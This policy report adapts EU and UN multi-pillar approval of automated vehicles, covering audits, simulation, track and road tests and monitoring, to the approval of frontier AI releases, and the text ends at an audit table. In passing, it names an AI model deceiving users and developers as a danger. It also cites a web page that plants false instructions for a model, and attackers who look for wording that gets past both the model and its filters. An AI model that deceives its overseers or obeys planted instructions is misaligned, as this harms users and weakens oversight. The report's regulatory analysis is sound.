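# Multi-pillar vehicle certification as a template for approving frontier AI deployment

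## How automated vehicles are approved, and why the method is considered for frontier AI

An automated driving system (ADS) is hardware and software that together perform the whole driving task within stated conditions. It steers, brakes, monitors the road and decides when to change lanes. In the European Union, a public authority must approve an ADS before the manufacturer can sell vehicles equipped with it. No single test can show that the system is safe, so the authority weighs several kinds of evidence: an audit of the manufacturer, simulations, tests on a closed track and on public roads, and reports from vehicles in service. Regulators call each kind of evidence a pillar and the method the multi-pillar approach.

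Frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, seem to pose a similar problem. Nobody can test them in every situation, developers keep changing them, and some of the evidence arrives only once the public is using them. Developers also mostly decide for themselves when a model is ready. A public authority would need a procedure to make that decision instead, and the vehicle rules provide one that governments have already negotiated in detail.

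### Type approval and self-certification

Type approval is one of two ways countries let new vehicles onto the market. A government body, called the approval authority, decides before sale whether a design meets the rules, and its approval covers every unit built to that design. The authority can leave the testing to a technical service, a test body that acts for it. The EU uses type approval. Under a 1958 UN treaty, manufacturers can sell autonomous vehicles produced in one member country in the others without further controls, as The Straits Times reported in *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026).

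The United States uses self-certification, in which the manufacturer declares that its product meets the rules and the government checks afterwards. According to *National and State-Level Approaches to Automated Vehicle Certification* (Ahsan, Al Hasan and colleagues, 2026), manufacturers certify automated vehicles against the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) then relies on defect investigations, mandatory crash reports and recalls. The standards do not explicitly address driverless systems, so a manufacturer can truthfully certify that a vehicle meets all of them without having shown much about how well it drives itself.

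The states fill part of the gap, because they control who may operate on their roads. Ahsan and colleagues compared ten jurisdictions and found three approaches. Georgia and North Carolina require little beyond registration, insurance and compliance with existing law. Arizona and Washington also require a plan for dealing with the police, a self-certification filed with the state, and reporting after deployment. California, Pennsylvania, Texas and the District of Columbia require a permit before operation, and a company that carries passengers in California needs permits from two agencies. Texas introduced its requirement only in September 2025. The United States therefore has a good deal of prior approval, but it covers operating vehicles in a particular place, while manufacturers certify the design themselves. Design and operation are harder to separate for AI, since the company that builds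 a model often also runs the service through which people use it.

### Why one driving test is not enough

Traditional vehicle approval relies on physical tests, which work well for many properties of a car. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025), a paper critical of current AI regulation, gives the example of a crash test. A car that withstands a crash at 100 km/h should also withstand one at any lower speed. Engineers know which variables determine the result, so they can use one measurement to predict the results of many untested cases.

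Safe driving in one scenario does not guarantee safe driving in a similar one. An automated driving system (ADS) that copes with another car cutting in at 100 km/h may still fail at 60 km/h because the sun is low or the other vehicle is towing something with an odd outline. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (Op den Camp and de Gelder, 2025) calls the number of scenarios an ADS may meet in its lifetime "virtually infinite", and variations in weather and light multiply them further.

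Showing by test driving alone that an ADS is as safe as a human driver would take millions of hours. The supplier Mobileye put the American death rate at about one per million hours of driving, a figure that Galassi and Lagrange (2020) repeat in *New approaches for automated vehicles certification*, a report for the European Commission's research centre. If deaths occur at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in n hours is e^(−λn), which falls to 5% when λn is about 3. To show with 95% confidence that an ADS does no worse than one death per million hours, the manufacturer would therefore need about three million hours without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night would take nearly three and a half years to reach that total, and after any large change to the software, those hours might no longer be valid evidence.

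Testers would also learn very little from most of those hours. PEGASUS, a German research project that Galassi and Lagrange describe, started from the assumption that critical situations are rare and randomly distributed in real traffic, and that most motorway driving contains none. In scenario-based testing, testers therefore look for the critical situations and test them directly. This reduces the mileage, but it raises the question of whether the list of scenarios is good enough.

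In the same report, the Dutch vehicle authority, the RDW, is recorded as holding in 2018 that European type approval was not sustainable for the coming generation of cars, which would be permanently connected and run on over 100 million lines of code. The RDW wanted virtual testing and a kind of driving licence for software. The EU kept type approval but required more kinds of evidence. According to the recitals of the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), performance requirements and tests must be supplemented because automated driving systems are complex. The regulation adds the manufacturer's safety documentation, a safety management system (the manufacturer's processes for finding, reducing and tracking risk over the product's life) and data from vehicles in use.

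### The scenario catalogue and the five pillars

Documents differ on how to count the pillars. *The use of scenarios for safety demonstration* (2023), an account of the UN method by the French transport ministry's directorate DGITM, lists a scenario library and five pillars. The first three columns of the table below draw mainly on it. The last column does not come from any vehicle document.

| Element | What it can show | What it cannot show | Nearest equivalent for a frontier model |
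|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario catalogue | Which situations the tests cover, and how much of the operating domain (the conditions the system is designed for) they represent | Whether the system handles any of them | A shared list of uses, misuses and failures to test |
| Audit | Whether the manufacturer has identified the hazards and has sound processes for dealing with them | How the system will behave in a particular situation | An audit of the developer's safety processes and of how staff follow them |
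| Simulation | Behaviour across a very large number of situations, including ones too dangerous to stage | Effects that the simulated sensors, roads or people get wrong | Automated evaluations with simulated users, tools and workplaces |
| Track test | How the real vehicle behaves in a few chosen situations, with repeats | Behaviour outside those few, or among real pedestrians (mannequins replace them) | Tests that outside evaluators run or witness in a closed environment |
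| Road test | Behaviour in real traffic, and problems that simulation and track tests miss | Most rare events, or the same event twice | Staged release: a trial with few or vetted users |
| In-service monitoring | Whether the safety level found before sale holds up in use | Anything in time for the first approval | Usage monitoring and incident reports |

One example is a cut-in, in which another car moves into the lane just ahead of the automated vehicle. The catalogue describes this scenario in general terms and leaves parameters such as the speeds, the gap and the weather open. The manufacturer can then simulate it with thousands of different values. DGITM prefers to draw these at random so that nobody can tune the system to a known set of cases, though it concedes that this may be more burdensome. On the track, testers stage a handful of cut-ins with the real vehicle, which must avoid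 a collision in cut-ins up to a certain severity. They can then run the same cases in the simulator, and if the results differ, the simulator needs correcting.

Testers can't arrange a cut-in on a public road, so they drive where and when one is likely and assess how the vehicle responds. The auditor checks whether the manufacturer anticipated the hazard and what it did about it. If vehicles encounter a kind of cut-in after release that isn't in the catalogue, that case is added so that other manufacturers can learn from it too.

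Inspectors need evidence from more than one pillar to answer some questions. ASAM, a standards body for vehicle testing, gives examples in *Testing and type approval*. An inspector needs the road tests, the in-service data and the scenario catalogue to judge whether a manufacturer has explored unknown hazards sufficiently. Judging whether the test tools are fit for use requires the audit, the tests and the monitoring.

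The manufacturer combines the results in a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use in stated conditions. Op den Camp and de Gelder describe two decisions based on the safety case. The manufacturer decides whether the system is ready for assessment, and the approval authority then decides whether it meets the legal requirements and may go on the road. They explain at length how to cover the operating domain with tests, but say much less about acceptance criteria (the level of risk or performance the applicant must show), an omission they acknowledge.

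The AI column of the table lists only approximate equivalents. A driving simulation uses a virtual road and often a virtual vehicle, whereas an AI evaluation usually runs the actual model and simulates only its users and surroundings, so the rows for simulation and track testing partly overlap. Staged release is an imperfect road test because vetted users are probably the people least likely to attack or misuse the model, while an automated vehicle on the road meets whoever happens to be there. The trial may therefore miss the behaviour that matters most.

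### From a carmakers' proposal to the 2026 rules

The carmakers' association OICA proposed a "3-pillar approach" in November 2018, when it submitted its *Proposal for the Future Certification of Automated/Autonomous Driving Systems* (2018) to the UN's vehicle regulators. GRVA, the working party on automated vehicles within the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29), developed the approach into the *New Assessment/Test Method for Automated Driving (NATM)* (2021). WP.29 adopted the NATM master document in June 2021 as a reference for its own groups, so the document did not bind manufacturers.

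In August 2022, the European Commission adopted binding rules, Regulation 2022/1426. As adopted, the regulation covers the ADS of fully automated vehicles in three uses: carrying passengers or goods within a predefined area, driving a predefined route between fixed points, and parking in a predefined facility. It does not cover private cars that drive themselves without such limits on location. At the UN, WP.29 endorsed a merged set of safety requirements and test methods in November 2024, but these were still guidelines.

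On 24 June 2026 WP.29 members voted twice on the same set of requirements, because two treaties with different members govern vehicle rules. The vote under the 1958 Agreement produced draft UN Regulation No. 185. According to The Straits Times, more than half of that agreement's 62 parties took part and voted unanimously in favour. The vote under a 1998 agreement, which has no mutual recognition, produced Global Technical Regulation No. 26. The United States, Canada and China were among the 13 countries in favour.

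Their legal effects differ. A global technical regulation changes no national law by itself. In its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), NHTSA says that each party to the 1998 agreement should start a process to adopt some or all of the text in its own rules, or explain in writing why it cannot. The United States can therefore support No. 26 and keep self-certification.

As of early December 2026, Regulation No. 185 is not yet adopted under the treaty, although headlines in June said "adopted". The UN Secretary-General received the draft on 28 July 2026 and notified the parties on 30 July. Under the terms of that notice (United Nations, 2026), the regulation counts as adopted unless more than one-fifth of the parties object within six months of the notification, by the end of January 2027. With 62 parties, thirteen objections would stop it. If adopted, it enters into force on the date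 of adoption, except for parties that have objected or have given notice that they will not apply it from that date. In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, UN News expected entry into force in roughly one month, which was about half a year too early.

The new texts also shift the balance among the pillars. Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told WP.29 in March 2026 that the drafts rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria (session record published with GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, 2026). This makes the rules easier to apply to AI, which has almost no agreed pass/fail tests for the gravest risks. It also makes approval depend more on the authority's ability to judge the applicant's own argument. How well authorities will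 do this is unknown, since nobody can yet hold an approval under No. 185. The motoring federation FIA, in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), called the rules the beginning of an evolving framework and warned against treating them as a definitive validation of the technology.

### Frontier models and the decision to release them

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. Carnegie Endowment (2025) listed large-scale cyberattacks, help with biological weapons and deception of users and developers among the possible dangers. It put the cost of producing such a model at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, so an approval authority would have few applicants. The authority would also face a problem that is rare with cars, which GovAI's *Frontier AI Regulation* calls the unexpected capabilities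 problem: developers cannot reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, and people keep discovering new abilities through further training, better prompts or added tools.

Developers currently decide whether to release their own frontier AI models, although laws in the EU and some US states now impose duties on them in that process. Leading companies have written safety frameworks. According to *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, these set out how companies assess a model's potential for catastrophic harm and what internal processes they use to reduce it. In practice, a company tests a new model for dangerous capabilities, compares the results with its framework, adds safeguards such as filters and usage monitoring, and may release the model to a small group first.

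This resembles American self-certification, except that a carmaker certifies against standards the government wrote, while an AI company that follows its own framework largely sets the standard and judges whether it has met it.

### Why the vehicle model

Earlier proposals to require approval of frontier models before deployment were usually modeled on another industry's regulation. At a US congressional hearing in 2023, Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor, called for a regime like the Food and Drug Administration's. Others developed this drug-approval approach further, though critics doubt that it fits AI. Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) based its proposal on US aircraft certification.

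Nobody appears to have proposed applying the whole vehicle model to frontier AI. The nearest precedent, *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026), proposes extending one part of it, the operating domain, to general AI systems, on the grounds that most audits of algorithms examine a system's general properties and ignore the conditions in which it will operate. This report therefore bases its comparison on the regulatory texts themselves.

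There are decent reasons to try the vehicle method on frontier AI. A drug stays the same after approval, but vehicle rules have to deal with software that changes while it is in use. The rules also assume that testing before release will miss problems, and they make monitoring a formal part of the method. Some automated vehicles are also coming to resemble frontier models. In October 2026 Japan submitted a paper to the UN drafting group on end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model does everything from perception to decision. According to the summary on GlobalAutoRegs, the paper raises concerns that would be familiar to AI evaluators: limited insight into how the model decides, results that are hard to reproduce, and accidents whose root cause investigators may not find. Japan wants the group to consider whether such systems need their own requirements.

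The most serious doubt is whether an AI model's risk can be measured. *Beyond Benchmarks* objects that a model can pass a benchmark and still behave unsafely in daily use, and that nobody can bound the risk because nobody knows which variables affect the output. Multi-pillar approval avoids part of this objection because it never relies on one test score. But vehicle assessors can also use data from ordinary traffic to estimate how often each scenario occurs. Op den Camp and de Gelder multiply that frequency by the probability of a crash and the severity of the consequences, then add up the results for every scenario in the ADS's operating domain to estimate its risk. This works because other drivers cut in at a roughly stable rate, whatever the automated car does. A person trying to misuse an AI model, however, looks for a request that works and then repeats it, so the frequency of the dangerous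 scenario depends on the very weakness the assessor is trying to measure.

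## Defining what is approved: the version, the conditions of use and the acceptable risk

An authority can't weigh evidence about a system until it knows exactly which system the evidence concerns, where people will use it and how safe it has to be. An applicant for EU approval of an ADS therefore starts by defining the vehicle type and its software, the operating domain, the scenarios the ADS must handle there, and the acceptance criterion. The manufacturer proposes most of this, and the authority checks whether it is sound.

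### The type and its software

Under the European Commission's 2022 rules, vehicles belong to one type if they don't differ in essential aspects, such as the design of the automated driving system or any vehicle feature that significantly influences its performance. The manufacturer also gives the software relevant to the approval an identification number. Whenever a vehicle records a collision, an emergency manoeuvre or a failure, the record must show which software was running. Otherwise nobody could tell whether a series of crashes involved the version the authority approved or a later one.

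The manufacturer's application has to describe the car and any back-end servers, roadside equipment or remote operator that safety depends on. The operating manual becomes an annex to the approval certificate.

For a frontier model, the authority could approve the weights (the learned numbers that determine the model's behaviour), the weights together with their safeguards, or the whole service. Weights are the easiest to identify, because any change to the file changes its digital fingerprint. But they are a poor guide to risk. In *An FDA for AI?*, a study of whether drug-style approval could work for frontier models, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) point out that a model's risk can change with fine-tuning (further training on new examples) and scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools and carry out tasks in many steps). The same weights might be harmless in a translation app and dangerous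 in an agent with the passwords to a hospital network. Approving weights alone makes sense mainly when the developer publishes them, because anyone can then remove the safeguards and the authority has to assume that someone will.

Approving the weights with their safeguards comes closer to what evaluators test, but it leaves out account checks, usage monitoring and tools. Approving the whole service covers all of these and best matches the EU application, which includes servers and remote operators. But several companies may run parts of the service. Deployers, the companies that build products on someone else's model, sometimes add their own monitoring and safeguards. Carpenter and Ezell conclude that regulators may want to approve deployers' actions as well, although deployers often have less expertise and information about the model than its developer.

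Approval would probably work best if it applied to the configuration the developer controls, meaning the weights, standing instructions, filters, tools, account rules and monitoring. The configuration would have a single identifier, which the service logs with every conversation. The approval covers deployers that keep to this configuration, but a deployer that switches off a filter or connects a new tool needs its own approval. How large a change should require a new decision is a separate question.

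Approving a service still doesn't protect the weights on the developer's servers. A drug that fails its trials and is never sold harms almost nobody, but Carpenter and Ezell note that someone could steal an unreleased model and use it. They ask whether some approvals should come before deployment, at the stage of a large training run.

### The operating domain

In the EU, the manufacturer sets the boundaries of the operating domain. The conditions an ADS must recognise include rain and snow, time of day, light, fog, lane markings, the category of road and, where relevant, the geographical area. It must detect when a condition no longer holds and anticipate leaving the domain. At the boundary it must perform a minimal risk manoeuvre, which brings the vehicle to a safe stop. The draft UN rules require a similar description of the domain, which according to the law firm Sidley also includes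 other road users and the traffic context.

A small domain makes approval easier to get, but the approval covers less. An ADS that drives only on motorways never has to turn across oncoming traffic at a junction without signals, so the manufacturer doesn't have to show that it can. *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024), guidance from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, advises treating anything the domain description leaves out as outside the domain. According to an addendum with the same title (Ciuffo, Reich and colleagues, 2025), a manufacturer who wants to include a new location must have the approval amended, possibly after further tests.

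Users of a general-purpose model choose their own tasks, many of which the developer will never have seen. A list of permitted tasks would be either impractically long or so broad that it excluded nothing. A better approach, based on the vehicle rules, would be to set boundaries that the system can detect and decide what it does when it reaches one. The table applies this approach to five possible boundaries for an AI service.

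| Possible boundary | How the service detects an exit | What happens at the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Tools: no access to outside computer systems | Reliably, since the developer controls which tools are connected | The action is unavailable |
| Unattended work: at most one hour without a person | Reliably, with a clock | The model pauses and asks the user |
| Users: vetted laboratories only | Fairly well, through identity checks that some people will evade | The user gets the general service |
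| Subject: no detailed laboratory methods for dangerous pathogens | With errors, through filters that read requests and answers | The model refuses |
| Purpose: no use intended to harm others | Poorly, since people can lie about their purpose | The developer closes the account if evidence emerges |

The boundaries near the top resemble those of a vehicle's operating domain, but purpose does not. Fog doesn't depend on what the passengers are planning, whereas a user's purpose may not be apparent from the request. A question about how a chemical plant's safety valves fail reads the same whether an engineer or a saboteur asks it. A ban on harmful purposes is a rule for users, and an authority shouldn't accept it as a limit on what it has to assess.

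Stopping safely can also be difficult. In a chat, the model can refuse, but an agent halfway through moving a company's records to a new database may do more damage by stopping at once than by finishing. The applicant would therefore need to specify a safe stopping procedure for each kind of unattended work.

### Scenarios, and whether threat models can replace them

The EU rules divide scenarios into three classes. Nominal scenarios are foreseeable, non-critical situations, such as a car ahead slowing down. Critical scenarios involve rare conditions or the limits of the system, such as low sun that blinds a camera. In failure scenarios, a component of the ADS or the vehicle breaks down.

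The manufacturer derives all the scenarios from the operating domain. It lists the objects the vehicle may meet there, what each might do, and how the ADS should respond. If a cyclist crosses the road, for example, the ADS should yield, slow down or stop. Engineers find critical scenarios by pushing the values in nominal scenarios to extremes or by using formal hazard analysis. They then choose specific speeds and distances and support them with traffic or accident data, though the values for critical scenarios shouldn't be limited to those already on record. Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues describe what is reasonably foreseeable as a continuum from ordinary braking by another driver to a sudden cut-in combined with full braking on a clear, fast road.

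For some scenarios the rules also specify how much the ADS must withstand. When another car cuts in, the time to collision is the gap divided by the closing speed. The ADS must avoid a crash if that time is longer than

v/(2β) + ρ + τ/2

where v is the closing speed, β the maximum braking deceleration (6 m/s² if the passengers are seated and belted), ρ the 0.1 seconds needed to begin emergency braking, and τ the 0.3 seconds needed to reach full braking. At a closing speed of 60 km/h this comes to 1.64 seconds, or a gap of about 27 metres. The requirement applies only if the other car was visible at least 0.72 seconds before it cut in. With a smaller gap, the rules no longer demand that the ADS avoid the collision.

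A developer could derive scenarios for an AI service in much the same way, by listing its users, tools and data, what might happen with each, and the right response. Nominal scenarios would include a parent asking about a child's medicine. A failure scenario might be an output filter outage, or a web page containing false instructions for the model.

Threat models belong among the critical scenarios. A threat model describes who might cause a harm, with what skills and resources, and through which steps. For example, it might describe a person with a biology degree, no laboratory experience and ten accounts who wants to make a toxin. Evaluators can vary the person's skill, the number of accounts and the time available, just as vehicle testers vary speeds and the gaps between vehicles.

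But no equation separates the attacks a model ought to withstand from those that would defeat any model. An authority could instead require the safeguards to hold against a person with a stated level of skill working for a stated number of hours. That would be workable, though someone would have to choose the skill level and the hours without a physical law to derive them from.

Vehicle regulators haven't solved this problem either. The manufacturer's hazard analysis must cover foreseeable misuse, intentional tampering and cybersecurity threats, but Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues acknowledge that the EU has little experience evaluating the residual risk from attacks on an ADS. The template is therefore weakest on attacks, the kind of scenario that matters most for frontier models.

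### The acceptance criterion

EU law requires an ADS to be free of unreasonable risk, which means that the overall risk to occupants and other road users must not exceed that of manually driven vehicles in comparable services and situations. The manufacturer defines the acceptance criterion used to demonstrate this. In a footnote, the European Commission gives an indicative figure of one death per ten million hours of operation (10⁻⁷ per hour), based on EU accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars. That is a tenth of the rate Mobileye gave for American driving, although the two figures may be based on different ways of counting hours and deaths.

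The figure isn't a legal limit. Ciuffo and colleagues give it as only one example in their guidance, under which manufacturers may also count deaths per kilometre or per trip, or use injuries or collisions instead. They also suggest comparing automated services with human-driven ones: shuttles with buses, robotaxis with taxis, hub-to-hub transport with trucks, and automated valet parking with ordinary parking.

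The UN baseline is more demanding. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a summary of the January draft, an ADS must perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver. Average accident figures include drunk, tired and reckless drivers, so a system could beat the average and still fall short of this standard. The standard is also harder to express as a number. Accident statistics don't clearly separate competent drivers from the rest, and the 2024 guidance warns that data on fatal crashes are especially biased. The guidance suggests that manufacturers could set a stricter threshold to compensate.

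An average can also hide a dangerous weakness. The EU rules therefore require the ADS to be compared with manual driving both overall and in each safety-relevant scenario, so a robotaxi that hits more cyclists than human drivers do can't make up for it by hitting fewer cars. The 2025 addendum by Ciuffo and colleagues reproduces the relevant passage.

For some uses of a frontier model, an evaluator could compare the model with people who do the same work. For example, the evaluator could put the same questions about drug interactions to pharmacists and to the model and compare the errors. This comparison is limited because a model may repeat one mistake to everyone who asks, while different pharmacists make different mistakes. Also, a robotaxi trip often replaces one that a person would have driven, but many of the questions people ask a model would otherwise have gone unasked, so a model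 could match the pharmacists' error rate and still increase the number of poisonings.

For misuse, the natural baseline is what the same person could achieve without the model. Evaluators call the increase over this baseline uplift. Measured uplift depends heavily on what "without the model" includes. If each developer counts its competitors' models as already available, every new release can show almost no uplift while the total danger keeps rising. An authority would have to set a fixed baseline, such as what a person can do with textbooks and an ordinary search engine.

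No human does the whole job of a general-purpose model, which may serve as programmer, tutor and confidant to millions of people, so truly comparable human data may not exist. In such cases, the 2024 guidance lets a vehicle manufacturer propose expert judgement or another method to the authority. An AI authority could allow the same, but the applicant would then propose the acceptance criterion and negotiate it with the authority. It would be safer for the authority to set the limit itself, as the approval authority does with the pass and fail criteria for tests under the EU's 2026 rules for automated valet parking.

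### Carpenter and Ezell's objections

Carpenter and Ezell doubt that the conditions for approval regulation exist yet. They define it as a regime in which a company must test a product and a regulator uses the results to permit or block its release. They argue that it works for drugs partly because a molecule is an identifiable unit, the main harms (such as liver damage) are known, and trials are large enough to measure those harms.

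They argue that a frontier model is much harder to define, because people all along the distribution chain can modify it. This affects evidence as well as legal scope. Researchers can pool the experiences of thousands of patients who took the same molecule, but incident reports from differently modified models may not describe the same product. Logging a configuration identifier with every conversation solves much of this problem for a hosted service, but not for published weights, which anyone can alter in private.

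Their objection about uncertainty is more serious. Under Knightian uncertainty, people can list the possible harms but can't assign probabilities to them. With AI, the list itself may be incomplete. Carpenter and Ezell compare red teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour, to the stress tests that regulators ran before the 2008 financial crisis. Those tests didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices because nobody had imagined one. By contrast, an ADS can fail in endless ways, but nearly all the failures that matter end in a familiar kind of collision.

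They also argue that the risks may spread. The vehicle template deals with harm to outsiders better than the drug template does, because a bad drug mostly harms the patient who takes it, while cars already endanger people who never agreed to ride in them, and the EU rules forbid an ADS to rank those people's lives below its occupants'. But a crash is over within seconds, whereas a pathogen or self-copying program made with a model's help can keep spreading after the developer has shut the model down, including into countries that never approved it.

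Carpenter and Ezell don't think any of this proves that approval is impossible. American drug regulation took most of a century to develop. The 1906 law let the government inspect drugs and remove them from the market, review before sale followed in the 1930s, and companies didn't have to prove effectiveness until 1962. They hope AI regulators can learn in a similar way from lighter rules and better tests, but concede that this approach fails if the first severe accident is hard to recover from.

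### Approving named uses or named harms

One way to answer these objections is to approve one narrow use at a time, as the EU has done with vehicles. Its small-series scheme allows no more than 1,500 registrations a year of each type of fully automated vehicle. According to the recitals of the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), adopted in March, it had become appropriate to lift this limit, starting with automated valet parking. The regulation caps the speed at 30 km/h, and users can normally switch the feature on only in a parking space or a designated handover area. Within those limits, the feature must avoid every collision with anyone or anything that cuts in, crosses or stands in its path. The cut-in formula, which allows for unavoidable crashes, does not apply. Because the use is so narrow, regulators could set a stricter safety requirement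 and lift the limit on registrations.

Approval for a named use could work for an AI service if the developer can enforce the limit technically. An airline's booking assistant that can only search flights and change reservations has a real operating domain, even if the underlying model could also write malicious code. The developer would have to show that customers can't get the assistant to do other work. This approach mostly fails for a general chat service, because the product is meant to let people use it for things nobody listed.

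An authority could instead assess a general service only for named harms, such as dangerous medical advice, help with biological weapons and help with cyberattacks, and approve it on that basis. Vehicle law is already piecemeal, with separate UN regulations for steering, braking and cybersecurity. The certificate would state which harms the authority had assessed and that it had assessed no others. This gives evaluators something definite to test and is the better option for general-purpose models. But it doesn't cover harms that nobody has thought of, and the public may well read "approved" as "safe" whatever the certificate says. A named-harm approval is defensible only if the authority can later add harms to the list and reopen existing approvals.

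### A worked example

Suppose a developer applies to offer a general-purpose model as a hosted service that handles 100 million conversations a day. The service and all its numbers are hypothetical.

| What the applicant fixes | In the example |
|---|---|
| Approved object | One configuration of weights, standing instructions, filters, tools, account rules and monitoring, with an identifier logged in every conversation |
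| Operating domain | Conversations with adult account holders in ten listed languages; web search and code execution in a sealed environment; no actions on outside systems and no customer fine-tuning |
| Scenarios | Nominal: everyday questions, including medical and legal ones. Critical: ambiguous requests, users in crisis, and threat models with stated attacker budgets. Failure: a filter outage, loss of monitoring, or corrupted search results |
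| Acceptance criterion | At most one serious harmful output per 10 million conversations |

A serious harmful output is one that would probably cause death or severe injury if acted on, such as a fatal dose presented as a safe one. The limit allows an average of ten such outputs a day, or 3,650 a year. It is numerically equal to the EU's indicative 10⁻⁷, but the two aren't comparable. The EU figure measures deaths per hour of driving, while this limit measures harmful outputs per conversation, and most people who receive bad advice don't die from it.

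When failures are measured per conversation, the overall rate can fall without medical users becoming any safer. This would happen if the developer put the model into a popular app where people mostly ask for jokes, because the number of conversations would rise. Separate limits for each scenario prevent this. Suppose 1% of the service's 100 million daily conversations are medical. All ten serious failures permitted each day could occur in those million conversations, and the service would still meet its overall limit. Medical users would then face one serious failure per 100,000 conversations, a hundred times the average. The example therefore applies the limit of one in 10 million to medical conversations separately, which permits about one serious failure every ten days.

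### Why a rate cannot cover a catastrophe

A rate suits harms of this kind because they are frequent enough to count. At the overall limit, the developer should expect about 70 serious harmful outputs a week, and that number would typically vary by about eight in either direction by chance. If an update doubled the rate, the weekly count would rise to around 140, and anyone who could detect the outputs would soon notice. Demonstrating the rate before release is much harder because it would take tens of millions of test conversations. But the rate can at least be measured, and an authority can tighten the limit as the service improves.

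Suppose one conversation gives somebody the decisive help they need to start a pandemic. A daily limit on serious harmful outputs would count it once, the same as a wrong dose, so the service could still be within its limit. Weighting outputs by severity doesn't solve this problem, because the authority would have to multiply an enormous harm by an unknown probability.

The authority could not learn that probability from experience in time either. One service might cause a catastrophe every ten years on average, and another every thousand. The chance of a first year without a catastrophe is about 90% for the first service and 99.9% for the second, so such a year gives the authority almost no evidence about which one it has approved. By contrast, even the worst car crash kills a limited number of people, and regulators can learn from it before the next one.

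Engineers sometimes estimate how often a very rare failure will happen by breaking it into parts. The 2024 guidance by Ciuffo and colleagues describes this method for cases where an ADS fails only if several independent weaknesses coincide. In the example, if the model wrongly answers one dangerous request in 1,000 and the output filter independently misses one dangerous answer in 1,000, only one request in a million gets through. But attackers look for wording that defeats both. Even if the model still answers only one dangerous request in 1,000, a filter that misses half of those answers lets through one request in 2,000, or 500 times as many.

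The example therefore needs a second acceptance criterion, which is not expressed as a rate. It covers substantial help with a biological weapon or a large-scale cyberattack. The developer must show that 20 specialists with 100 accounts and six weeks can't obtain such help from the service. The specialists then repeat the exercise with the filters switched off, so that the authority knows how much the result depends on the filters. Requiring a demonstration also follows Carpenter and Ezell's warning that a horrific imagined outcome should not by itself trigger the most restrictive response. A pass would show only that these 20 people failed in six weeks, so the authority would have to judge how much more capable and patient a real attacker might be.

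## Auditing how the developer manages safety

An EU authority can approve an ADS only if the manufacturer holds a certificate for its safety management system. The certificate covers how the company works. For example, when a test driver reports a near miss, someone should record it, someone who can delay the release should hear of it, and any fix should reach vehicles already on the road. This audit would need less adapting for a frontier AI developer than the other pillars would, but it depends heavily on what the company lets the auditor see.

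### How the EU audit works

The manufacturer applies by submitting a signed declaration and documents that describe its safety management system. In the model form attached to the European Commission's rules, as adopted in 2022, the company attests that it has the necessary processes in place and will maintain them. These processes must cover the period from design to decommissioning and include testing, failure tracking and the decision to release. The departments responsible for safety and cybersecurity must have effective ways to communicate with each other.

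The authority or its technical service then makes spot checks to see whether the company works as described. An auditor might pick a braking fault from last spring and ask for the original report, the decision about it, the software change and the repeat test. These checks are more likely to catch common lapses than rare ones. If staff skipped a required step in 10% of cases, the chance that 20 randomly chosen records include at least one lapse is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. If they skipped it in 1% of cases, the chance is about 18%. Auditors can improve these odds, provided they choose the records themselves, by taking them from the weeks before a deadline, when staff are most tempted to skip steps.

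The documentation has three parts. A brief information document becomes part of the approval. The authority also receives a fuller package, which must remain available for at least ten years after production ends. The manufacturer keeps the confidential material, including its hazard analyses and detailed test results, for the same period and opens it to inspection, for instance at its engineering site, so the auditor can read the most sensitive documents without taking them away. The technical service must also record which version of each document it inspected, so that investigators can later establish what the manufacturer showed it.

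A manufacturer that passes the audit receives a certificate valid for at most three years. The authority can recheck the manufacturer at any time, and must withdraw the certificate if it finds major failings that the manufacturer doesn't address immediately. The manufacturer must report any change that affects the certificate, and the authority decides whether to make new checks. If the certificate expires or is withdrawn, the vehicle can also lose its approval.

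Between these visits, the manufacturer must show that independent internal auditors check regularly, for example every two years, whether staff follow the processes. It also needs contracts or similar arrangements to ensure that its suppliers meet most of the same requirements. Otherwise a carmaker with excellent safety processes could install a sensor from a supplier that doesn't track faults in its products.

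### What frontier developers already have

An AI company's safety framework is the obvious thing to audit. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) compares the rules on such frameworks in several countries. California's Senate Bill 53, in effect since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risks and follow it. New York passed a similar law in December 2025.

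The safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is more specific. A developer that signs the code has to write a framework before putting a model on the market. The framework should define tiers of risk by measurable capabilities, with at least one tier that no current model has reached, and estimate when the developer's models will exceed the highest tier they have reached. It should also set trigger points for further evaluations. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the EU's AI Act.

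China already requires providers of public-facing generative AI to register their models and pass a security assessment before release. But Zhang and colleagues say that Chinese rules mainly target harmful content and security problems rather than catastrophes, and recommend that regulators make frontier safety frameworks mandatory.

An auditor can compare a company's conduct with its published framework. If the company has promised a cyberattack evaluation at every trigger point, the auditor can list the past year's trigger points and ask for each result. Other promises are harder to check. A framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the company Concordia AI sets a "red line" at lowering the barriers to acquiring harmful biological agents, and names benchmarks for testing this. An auditor can easily find out whether a developer ran the benchmarks, but deciding whether the results show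 a lowered barrier takes scientific judgement.

| Element of the vehicle audit | Nearest equivalent at a frontier developer | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Documents describing the safety system | A published safety framework | A common, detailed list of required processes |
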